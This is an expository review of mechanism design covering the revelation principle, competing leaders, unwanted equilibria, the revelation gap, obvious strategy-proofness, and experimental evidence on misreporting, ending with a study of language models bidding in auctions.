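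Besides informing the leader about the type, an output message in the original mechanism could randomise the outcome or select which of several equilibria both sides play next. The new mechanism randomises the outcome in its third step. To select the equilibrium, Doval and Skreta add a public coin toss at the start of each period. The toss can replace the message because, once the leader's belief and the outcome are fixed, the choice between equilibria contains no further information about the type.

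With this result, the leader no longer has to work out how a follower might mix truth and lies over many periods. She chooses φ and the outcomes subject to four constraints: the follower takes part, he reports honestly, the beliefs obey Bayes' rule, and her own later choices are optimal given those beliefs. The last constraint applies because she cannot commit. Bester and Strausz's earlier theorem covered a finite number of types and did not always cover the leader's best equilibrium in relationships with no fixed end. Doval and Skreta's theorem covers a continuum of types and an unlimited number of periods.

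Skreta (2006) found that a seller of a durable good who cannot commit to future prices does best to post a price in each period, assuming the seller sees the buyer's messages. Doval and Skreta's method lets the mechanism hide those messages, and they show that the seller can then sometimes earn more by combining posted prices with rationing, so that some buyers who would pay the price do not get the good. Because a buyer who leaves without the good may have been willing to pay, the seller learns less from his leaving. *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (Doval and Skreta, 2019) extends the analysis to sales with no final period and shows that the seller's problem is formally equivalent to a game that a person plays against his future selves.

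The leader still needs some power to commit. She must run the current mechanism as announced and not read the follower's report, even though she would profit from reading it. If nobody trusts her to do this, she would need an independent party to handle the reports.

### Agents who know what other leaders offer

A leader who can commit may still need more than type reports if her followers also deal with other leaders. Suppose two shops sell the same item to three customers who each value it at 10, and supplying it costs the shops nothing. Everyone knows this value, so the customers have no private types to report, and a direct mechanism is a fixed price. If both shops charge 10, either can cut its price to 9 and win all the customers, so those prices are not an equilibrium.

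But each customer knows something that would be useful to a shop, namely what the other shop charges. Suppose each shop announces that its price is 10 unless at least two customers report that its rival has cut its price, in which case it will give the item away. If neither shop has cut its price, a single false report changes nothing, so no customer gains by lying alone. If one shop does cut its price, the customers report this, the other shop charges nothing, and the first shop sells nothing. Both shops therefore keep charging 10. (The customers would all gain by lying together, so the shops rely on them not to.)

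Reports about rivals' offers lead to a regress. If the second shop's price depends on what customers say about the first shop, a full description of its offer must include how it responds to descriptions of the first shop's offer, which depends on descriptions of the second shop's, and so on. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, recount how Larry Epstein and Michael Peters solved this in 1999 by constructing a set of messages rich enough to contain all these descriptions. An agent's type, in this enlarged sense, consists of his private information and what he knows about the other leaders' mechanisms.

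Epstein and Peters proved that any equilibrium outcome of competition between leaders can also arise when the leaders use only *universal mechanisms*, in which agents report this enlarged type. Their theorem covers equilibria without randomisation, in which each agent deals with only one leader. It restores the revelation principle in form, but these reports are far too complicated for a designer to use like ordinary type reports.

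Takuro Yamashita found a simpler approach in 2010 for three or more agents. Each agent tells each leader his type and recommends a direct mechanism for her to use. She follows a recommendation if all the agents, or all but one, agree on it. If a leader changes her offer, the agents can punish her by changing what they recommend to the other leaders. Yamashita showed that leaders can then sustain any truthful rule that uses no lotteries and gives each leader at least a certain minimum payoff. Many outcomes meet this condition, so the theory predicts little about what competing leaders will do.

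### Menus for a single follower

With only one follower, the solution is much simpler: leaders need only offer him menus. Peters, Martimort and Stole, and later Pavan and Calzolari proved that any equilibrium outcome the leaders could reach with more elaborate mechanisms is also an equilibrium outcome when each leader posts a menu and lets him choose. He does not have to report what the other leaders offer, because he takes it into account when he chooses.

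Menus and direct mechanisms are equivalent when there is one leader, but with two, a leader may need a menu with more items than the follower has types. Suppose a pub buys ale from one brewery and cider from another. The cider brewery can set a low or a high price, and the ale brewery can offer a standard delivery, a large one, or a choice between them. Each cell gives the pub's payoff, then the cider brewery's.

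| | Low cider price | High cider price |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard ale delivery** | 5, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **Large ale delivery** | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |

The pub has only one type, so a direct mechanism for the ale brewery consists of a single delivery. If the ale brewery offers only the standard delivery, the cider brewery raises its price and earns 3 instead of 2. If the ale brewery offers a choice between a standard and a large delivery, the pub takes the standard one while cider is cheap, but would switch to the large one if cider became expensive. The cider brewery would then earn 1, so it keeps its price low. If the ale brewery profits most when the pub takes a standard delivery and cider is cheap, it does better by keeping the large delivery on the menu, even though the pub never orders it.

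### Leaders who tell agents different things

In all these models, each leader announces her mechanism publicly. Attar and colleagues also let her privately tell each agent something about how it works. For example, an auctioneer might tell only some bidders the lowest price she will accept. Such private disclosures can make new outcomes possible when two or more leaders share at least two agents, but not when there is a single leader and the agents only report.

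One reason is that they let leaders pass information to each other through agents who cannot read it. In one of the paper's examples, two leaders cannot talk to each other. Each earns 10 if their decisions fit together and suit the state of the world, and takes a loss otherwise. Only the second agent knows whether the state is low or high. The second leader chooses C with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3. The first leader needs to know both this choice and the state.

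If the second leader told the agents her choice, the second agent would not always be honest about the state. When the state is low, his payoffs are:

| | Leader chose C | Leader chose D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He reports "low"** | 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| **He reports "high"** | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

An agent who knew that the leader had chosen C would report "high" to get 5 instead of 3, but an agent who does not know the leader's choice expects 4.5 from either report and so is willing to be honest.

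So the second leader privately gives each agent a number, 1 or 2, and chooses C if the numbers match and D if they differ. The numbers match two times in three whichever number an agent has, so he learns nothing about her choice from his own number. Both agents then report their numbers to the first leader, who compares them to work out what the second leader chose. If an agent lied about his number, the first leader would choose wrongly and the agent's own expected payoff would fall. Attar and colleagues prove that without private disclosures the leaders cannot both be sure of earning 10, even with universal mechanisms.

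A leader can also use private disclosures to protect herself from a rival. In another example, one leader gets 5 if her rival makes the right choice for the state of the world and 6 if he makes the wrong one, and his payoffs are the opposite of hers. He depends on three agents, two of whom know the state. With public mechanisms, in one equilibrium the agents guide him to the right choice every time, so she gets only 5.

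Suppose she makes her own decision at random and tells only one of the two informed agents what it is. In each state, the agents get 8 or 1 if the rival chooses correctly, depending on her decision, and 4.5 if he chooses wrongly. When her decision means that the correct choice would give the agents 1, the agent she has told wants the rival to choose wrongly, as she does, so the rival cannot rely on that agent. The rival also cannot rely on the other informed agent alone, who does not know her decision and may prefer the same choice in both states. She is therefore guaranteed at least 5⅙ on average. If she told both informed agents, the rival could check each one's report against the other's and again hold her to 5.

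Attar and colleagues then prove a revelation principle for leaders who can make private disclosures. Each leader asks each agent for an *extended type*, meaning the agent's original type and the private signals he has received from the other leaders. The agents report both honestly as long as no leader departs from the equilibrium. One round of signals followed by one round of reports is enough, because further rounds would not make any new outcome possible.

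## Whether agents play the truthful equilibrium

A truthful rule makes honest reporting an equilibrium, but the same rule may have other equilibria in which people lie. This hardly matters with a single follower, who has nobody to coordinate with, but when there are several agents, the best report for each can depend on what the others do. Hammond cites Demski and Sappington (1984), who showed that two agents who know about each other can sometimes move together to an untruthful equilibrium that both prefer. Even when honesty is best whatever the others do, many people still misreport.

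### Two agents who lie together

Whitmeyer gives an example with two agents, each equally likely to be type 0 or type 1. The leader asks both for their types, and the outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent gets 0 if both are honest or both lie, and loses 1 if only one lies. Suppose the leader gets 4 if both are honest, 2 if both lie and 1 if only one lies.

Each agent will be honest if it expects the other to be honest and lie if it expects the other to lie, so joint honesty and joint lying are both equilibria. In the remaining equilibria, each agent lies half the time on average, and the leader expects ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 2. So she gets 4 if the agents settle on honesty and 2 otherwise. The agents have no reason to prefer honesty, since joint honesty and joint lying both give them 0.

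The leader can solve this by adding one message, which we can call "pass". Whitmeyer chooses the outcomes after a pass so that an agent's payoffs are:

| | Other is honest | Other lies | Other passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Lies** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Passes** | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Passing is better than lying whatever the other agent does, so nobody lies. Once each agent knows the other won't lie, honesty gives each of them 0 and passing gives −½, so nobody passes either. In the only remaining equilibrium, both agents are honest and the leader gets 4. As with Sugaya and Wolitzky's free pass, the extra message works even though nobody sends it.

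A direct mechanism cannot include such a message. To earn 4, the leader needs a different outcome for each of the four pairs of types. Each agent has two possible reports, so there are only four pairs of reports, and she needs all of them for the honest outcomes. Any direct mechanism that can earn her 4 is therefore the original one, perhaps with the labels swapped, and joint lying is still an equilibrium.

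### Why the principle requires optimism

The usual proof of the revelation principle still works here and turns the three-message mechanism into a direct one in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium worth 4 to the leader. Whether she loses by switching depends on which equilibrium she expects. If she counts on the best one, both mechanisms are worth 4 to her. The direct mechanism is worth only 2 if she prepares for the worst equilibrium, and 3 if she averages the two.

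Whitmeyer's theorem covers all such attitudes. Let S be the set of payoffs the leader could get in the various equilibria of a mechanism, and let W(S) be the value she puts on that mechanism. W(S) can be anything between the worst and the best payoff in S, as long as small changes in S change it only slightly. She then loses nothing in any environment by using only truthful direct mechanisms if and only if

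W(S) = max S for every S.

For any other W, Whitmeyer constructs an environment with two agents in which a mechanism with extra messages beats every direct one. This is true even when types are independent and agents have *private values*, meaning that an agent's payoff depends only on the outcome and his own type.

Economists already knew that direct mechanisms can have unwanted equilibria. Repullo (1985), Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1990) and Jackson (1991) worked on *full implementation*, which requires every equilibrium of a mechanism to have an acceptable outcome. Palfrey and Srivastava (1989) gave an example of a rule that an indirect mechanism fully implements, but for which every equivalent direct mechanism has additional equilibrium outcomes.

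The principle requires even more if the agents know the prior and the leader does not. Suppose an agent of a certain type gets 0 if he lies. If he is honest, he gets 1 when the other agent is type 0 and −1 when the other is type 1. His expected payoff from honesty is 0.2 if type 0 has probability 0.6, but −0.2 if it has probability 0.4, in which case he lies. A leader who considers both priors possible therefore cannot rely on him to be honest.

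Whitmeyer shows that the principle holds in every environment only if all the priors the leader considers possible give each agent the same beliefs about the others once he knows his own type. The leader must therefore know the prior exactly if two or more agents have private information. If only one does, several priors can satisfy the condition, but for the principle to hold she must also judge each mechanism by the prior and equilibrium that suit her best. A leader who wants protection against an unfavourable prior may therefore do better with an indirect mechanism.

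### Payments that leave only the truthful equilibrium

In one important case, the leader can get rid of the unwanted equilibria without extra messages. Whitmeyer assumes that types are independent, values are private, the leader knows the prior, and she can set payments of any size. Then, if agents are willing to take part in an equilibrium of any mechanism, the leader can earn almost the same amount with a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful.

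The leader starts from a direct mechanism in which honesty is strictly best for each agent if the others are honest. She may have to give up a small amount to get this strict preference. She then adds bets between the agents. Suppose there are two agents, each equally likely to be type 0 or type 1. The second agent pays the first if their reports match, and the first pays the second if they differ.

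If an agent's opponent is honest, the agent breaks even on the bets on average whatever he reports, because the opponent's report is equally likely to match his or not. The bets therefore give him no new reason to lie. But if the second agent reported type 1 in 70% of cases, the first could profit by always reporting type 1 to match it, and the second would then want to report type 0. When the stakes are large enough, each agent in equilibrium must report each type almost exactly as often as it occurs.

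Agents could lie and still produce the right frequencies of reports, for example if each type always claimed to be the other. Private values and independent types rule this out. An agent then cares how often the others make each report, but not whether their reports are true. If those frequencies match the honest ones, his incentives are the same as if everyone else were honest, so honesty is strictly best for him. The result does not cover the two-agent example above, because each agent's payoff there depends on whether the other has lied.

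The bets average zero when everyone is honest, but an honest agent can still win or lose a large sum on any one occasion. This makes the bets unsuitable for agents who dislike risk or have little money.

### The revelation gap

Even when multiple equilibria are not the problem, a leader who does not know the prior can lose by insisting on truthful mechanisms. She would have to play the agents' strategies for them, and she may be unable to work out what those strategies are. *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design* (Feng and Hartline, 2018) proposed a measure of this loss called the *revelation gap*.

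Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, defines it on a scale from 0 to 1. For each prior, compare what a mechanism achieves with what the leader could achieve if she knew the prior. The mechanism's guarantee is the lowest such share over all priors, and an indirect mechanism must deliver it in every equilibrium. If ρ is the best guarantee of any mechanism and ρ_T is the best guarantee of a truthful one, the gap is

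1 − ρ_T/ρ.

The gap can be as large as 1, as in trade between one seller and one buyer. The leader can toss a coin to decide which of them names a price, and the other then accepts or refuses it. Whoever names the price bases it on what he knows about the other's likely value. This simple procedure always achieves at least half the gains from trade of the best mechanism for the prior.

No truthful mechanism can guarantee any share of those gains without a subsidy. It has to work for every prior, including priors under which each trader's value is certain, so honesty must be best whatever the other trader reports. Suppose it carried out every worthwhile trade at least half the time, and exactly half the time when the seller's cost is $20 and the buyer's value is $100. The buyer could claim a value just above $20 and still get the item at least half the time, on terms that a buyer with that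 lower value would accept. He must therefore gain at least about ½ × $80 = $40 from reporting honestly. The seller must also gain at least about $40, because he could claim a cost just below $100. But trading half the time creates only $40 for the two to share. The same contradiction arises for any minimum probability above zero.

Hartline's review covers two other settings, in which the gap is smaller:

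| | Best guarantee, any mechanism | Best guarantee, truthful | Revelation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade between two people** | at least 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Selling with one sample** | 0.772 to 0.931 | 0.644 to 0.648 | 0.16 to 0.31 |
| **Bidders with equal budgets** | 1 | 0.37 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.63 |

In the second row, a seller knows one value drawn from the same distribution as the buyer's, and wants as much revenue as possible. *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (2021) gives an indirect mechanism for distributions without long tails. The seller offers the item for 0.824 times the sample, and the buyer must accept or refuse before he sees the sample. He accepts if his value is at least 0.824 times the distribution's average, so the seller's effective price depends on an average that only the buyer knows.

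In the third row, the leader wants the item to go to the bidder who values it most, but all bidders have the same limited budget. Under a condition on the distribution of values, an auction in which every bidder pays his bid, whether or not he wins, does as well as the best mechanism for each prior. The bidders make adjustments through their strategies that a truthful mechanism could make only by using the prior.

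These comparisons depend on what the leader may ask. If agents know the prior, she could ask them for it and check their answers against one another. In some settings, she could then do as well as if she knew the prior herself. Hartline considers this a weakness of the model, since asking people to report probability distributions is hardly practical.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

Other equilibria matter less when a mechanism is *strategy-proof*, meaning that honesty is a dominant strategy. But an agent still has to recognise that honesty is best, and the way the mechanism presents his choice can make this easy or hard.

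People bid closer to their true values in an ascending clock auction than in a sealed-bid second-price auction, even though the two are equivalent under the revelation principle. In the clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and he pays the price at which his last rival quit. Choosing when to quit is like choosing a bid in the second-price auction. If the leader asked each bidder for his value and then played the clock auction for him, she would be running a second-price auction.

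Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explains the difference with a stricter version of dominance. Take a strategy s and an alternative s′, and consider the first point at which they call for different actions. Strategy s is *obviously dominant* if, for every alternative s′,

the worst payoff from s ≥ the best payoff from s′,

where the worst and best cases cover everything the others might do from that point on. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every agent always has an obviously dominant strategy. Ordinary dominance requires only that s does at least as well as s′ in each case separately.

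Suppose a bidder values an item at $10 and the clock stands at $6. If he quits, he gets 0. If he stays and plans to quit at $10, the worst he can get is also 0, so staying is obviously best. In a sealed-bid auction, he might win for $2 if he bids $11, and he might win nothing if he bids $10. The best case from $11 is better than the worst case from $10, so honesty is not obviously dominant. To see that $11 is a mistake, he has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids. The results differ only if the highest rival bid is between $10 and $11, in which case he wins with the $11 bid but pays more than the item is worth to him.

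Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who knows the possible outcomes of each strategy, but cannot compare strategies case by case, can recognise it as dominant.

### Testing the difference

Li tested this in 2015 with 144 people at Ohio State University, who played in groups of four for real money. Half the groups played ten rounds of a second-price auction and half played ten rounds of a clock auction. The prize's value to each player was a common amount between $10 and $110 plus a private amount of up to $20.

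Each group then played a less familiar version of its auction. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won only if his bid exceeded the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3, and he then paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. In the clock version, the last remaining bidder won only if he stayed in while the price rose by the random amount. Bidding one's value was still a dominant strategy in the sealed-bid version and an obviously dominant one in the clock version.

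Finally, the players divided four cash prizes worth up to $1.25 each, in a random order of priority. In one version, they submitted ranked lists, and a computer gave each player the remaining prize he had ranked highest. In the other, they took turns picking a prize.

| | All at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| **Auction, average price error, rounds 1–5** | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| **Auction, average price error, rounds 6–10** | $4.99 | $1.77 |
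| **Unfamiliar auction, rounds 1–5** | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| **Unfamiliar auction, rounds 6–10** | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| **Prizes, games with the predicted outcome** | 64% | 93% |

The price error is the difference between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. An error of $8 is large, since an auction winner could expect a profit of only about $4 if everyone bid honestly. Some players in the second-price auction improved with practice, but their errors in the last five rounds were still larger than those of beginners in the clock auction.

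However, the clock auction differs from the sealed-bid auction in several ways at once. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these differences in a 2022 experiment, which Zhang (2026) reviews in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*. In one version, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock determine the result. They had the same options as in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, so the mechanism was not obviously strategy-proof, yet this version removed about half of the difference in errors between the two auctions. Letting people bid while the clock ran removed a further 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing them when their rivals quit accounted for almost 40%, although this information should not affect a bidder who knows his own value.

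Zhang thinks the clock helps because it leads people to compare each bid with the next one up. Suppose an item is worth $3.50 to a bidder, bids are in whole dollars, and nobody wins if the highest bids tie. The best bid is then $4. The bidder has to consider rival bids of $4, $5 and $6 to see that $4 is better than $7, but only a rival bid of $4 to see that it is better than $5. Zhang accepts that people may instead have learned from watching the clock after each bid.

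Some simple games are also not obviously strategy-proof. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10, and each receives his own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is plainly best, but it is not obviously dominant because it could earn as little as 10, while picking 9 could earn as much as 209. Conversely, a Sudoku puzzle meets Li's condition because the solver faces no uncertainty about what anyone else will do, but solving it can still be hard.

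Experiments with other mechanisms have had mixed results. Bó and Hakimov (2024) tested three versions of a procedure in which people choose objects in order of priority. Honest play rose from 72% with ranked lists to 75% when people made tentative picks from a series of menus, and to 98% in the obviously strategy-proof version. But moving from menus to the obviously strategy-proof version did not improve the objects people received. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2026) tested an obviously strategy-proof way to divide a limited supply. People chose actions consistent with honesty more often, but groups did not reach the intended division more often, which the researchers attribute to mistakes that accumulated over several moves.

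### Misreports in matching markets

Some people misreport even when their careers are at stake, not only in laboratory experiments where a mistake may cost a few dollars. In the United States, new doctors get their first hospital jobs through a central match. An algorithm applies to programmes in the order each applicant ranks them. A programme provisionally keeps its preferred applicants, and those it rejects move on to their next choice. A rejection does not hurt an applicant's chances at the next programme, so honest ranking is a dominant strategy in the basic version of this algorithm, called *deferred acceptance*. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, cites an estimate that an applicant could gain by misreporting in the modern version only about one time in 10,000. The organisers prominently advise applicants to rank programmes honestly.

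Even so, when Rees-Jones surveyed students at 23 medical schools for *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, 17% said their rankings had not been truthful, and 5% said they had misreported for strategic reasons. Strategic misreporting was more common among men, students with lower academic performance and applicants to competitive specialties.

Researchers can identify misreporting in an experiment because they set the students' true preferences, which a survey cannot establish. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 medical students a similar matching task, with money at stake, just after they had taken part in the real match. Of these students, 23% misreported their preferences, so recent experience with such a system had not taught all of them to report truthfully.

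Real rankings can also reveal mistakes, as when university applicants rank a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one. In *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer treat the number of these obvious misreports as a lower bound on all misreports, because researchers cannot tell when an applicant has failed to put his favourite programme first. They also found that applicants under-report these mistakes in surveys, so the true share among medical students may be higher than 17%. A misreport can also affect other applicants by freeing a place that one of them wants or taking one that another would have had.

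### Confusion, distrust and harmless lies

The clearest evidence of confusion comes from a task with no opponents. Cason and Plott (2014) gave people a card worth $2 and asked them to name a selling price. A random price then determined whether they sold, and those who sold received that price instead of their own. The best answer was therefore $2, but Zhang reports that five out of six people gave a different answer on their first attempt. Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues (2017), in *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?*, reviewed matching markets in several countries and found that people with lower cognitive ability were more likely to misreport, which also suggests confusion.

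Explaining the rules differently does not always make people more truthful. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) told bidders in a second-price auction that the other bids fixed a price and that their own bid decided only whether they bought at it. This did not make them bid more honestly, although a similar explanation helped people in a voting experiment.

Other people may understand the rules but doubt that the leader will follow them. If a bidder in a sealed-bid second-price auction suspects that the seller will invent a rival bid just below his own, he should bid less than his value. In a clock auction, he should still stay in until the price reaches his value, because he never has to pay more than a price he has accepted. Li proves more generally that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can implement exactly the rules that a leader can implement when she can promise each agent only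 what he can check for himself. Such a mechanism could therefore improve behaviour by reducing either confusion or distrust. But distrust of this kind should make people bid below their values, and people in second-price experiments usually bid above them.

Distrust could matter more outside the laboratory, where participants may have good reason to doubt what an organiser tells them. Li gives the example of Google, whose advertising material seemed to imply that one of its auctions was strategy-proof when it was not.

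Some misreports do little or no harm to the person who makes them. A student who is certain not to win a scholarship loses nothing by ranking the scholarship place too low. This may be one reason Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues found more misreporting among people who expected stronger competition. Small errors in a second-price auction also do the bidder little harm. Suppose a bidder values an item at $25 and faces two rivals whose bids are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. Overbidding by $1 costs him about one cent on average, and overbidding by $10 costs him about $1.27.

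Harmless lies could explain why Bó and Hakimov's obviously strategy-proof version made participants more honest but did not get them better objects. They cannot explain the difference between 64% and 93% in Li's prize game, because Li counted outcomes, not rankings. For example, a player who chooses last gets the same prize whatever list he submits, so his lies do not affect the figures. Confusion therefore seems the best explanation for most of the errors in the laboratory. It is harder to separate from the other two explanations in matching markets, because researchers rarely know what an applicant believed about the organiser or his own chances.

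### Language models as bidders

Language models make some similar mistakes. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four models bid in auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. The table shows how far, on average, the models' bids, or the prices at which they quit, were from their values.

| | Second-price auction | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
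| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| **GPT-4o** | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Unlike people, the models bid too little. Before each bid they wrote a short plan, and in the second-price auction the most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin. This would make sense if the winner paid his own bid. The plans may not reflect how the models reached their decisions, but they usually matched the bids that followed.

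Telling the models what happens when a bidder wins or loses reduced the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.29. Reminding them that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not what he pays, reduced it to $1.95. Both effects fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for all twenty prompts tested. Asking the models to think about their opponents' likely bids made the errors larger.

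The same models ranked schools under deferred acceptance and put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. The error rate fell to 0.2% when the prompt explained that a rejection only sends a student on to the next choice.

Zhu and colleagues chose these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, because they still made enough mistakes to study. More capable models already bid close to their true values, so changes to the auction or the prompt could do little to improve their bids.
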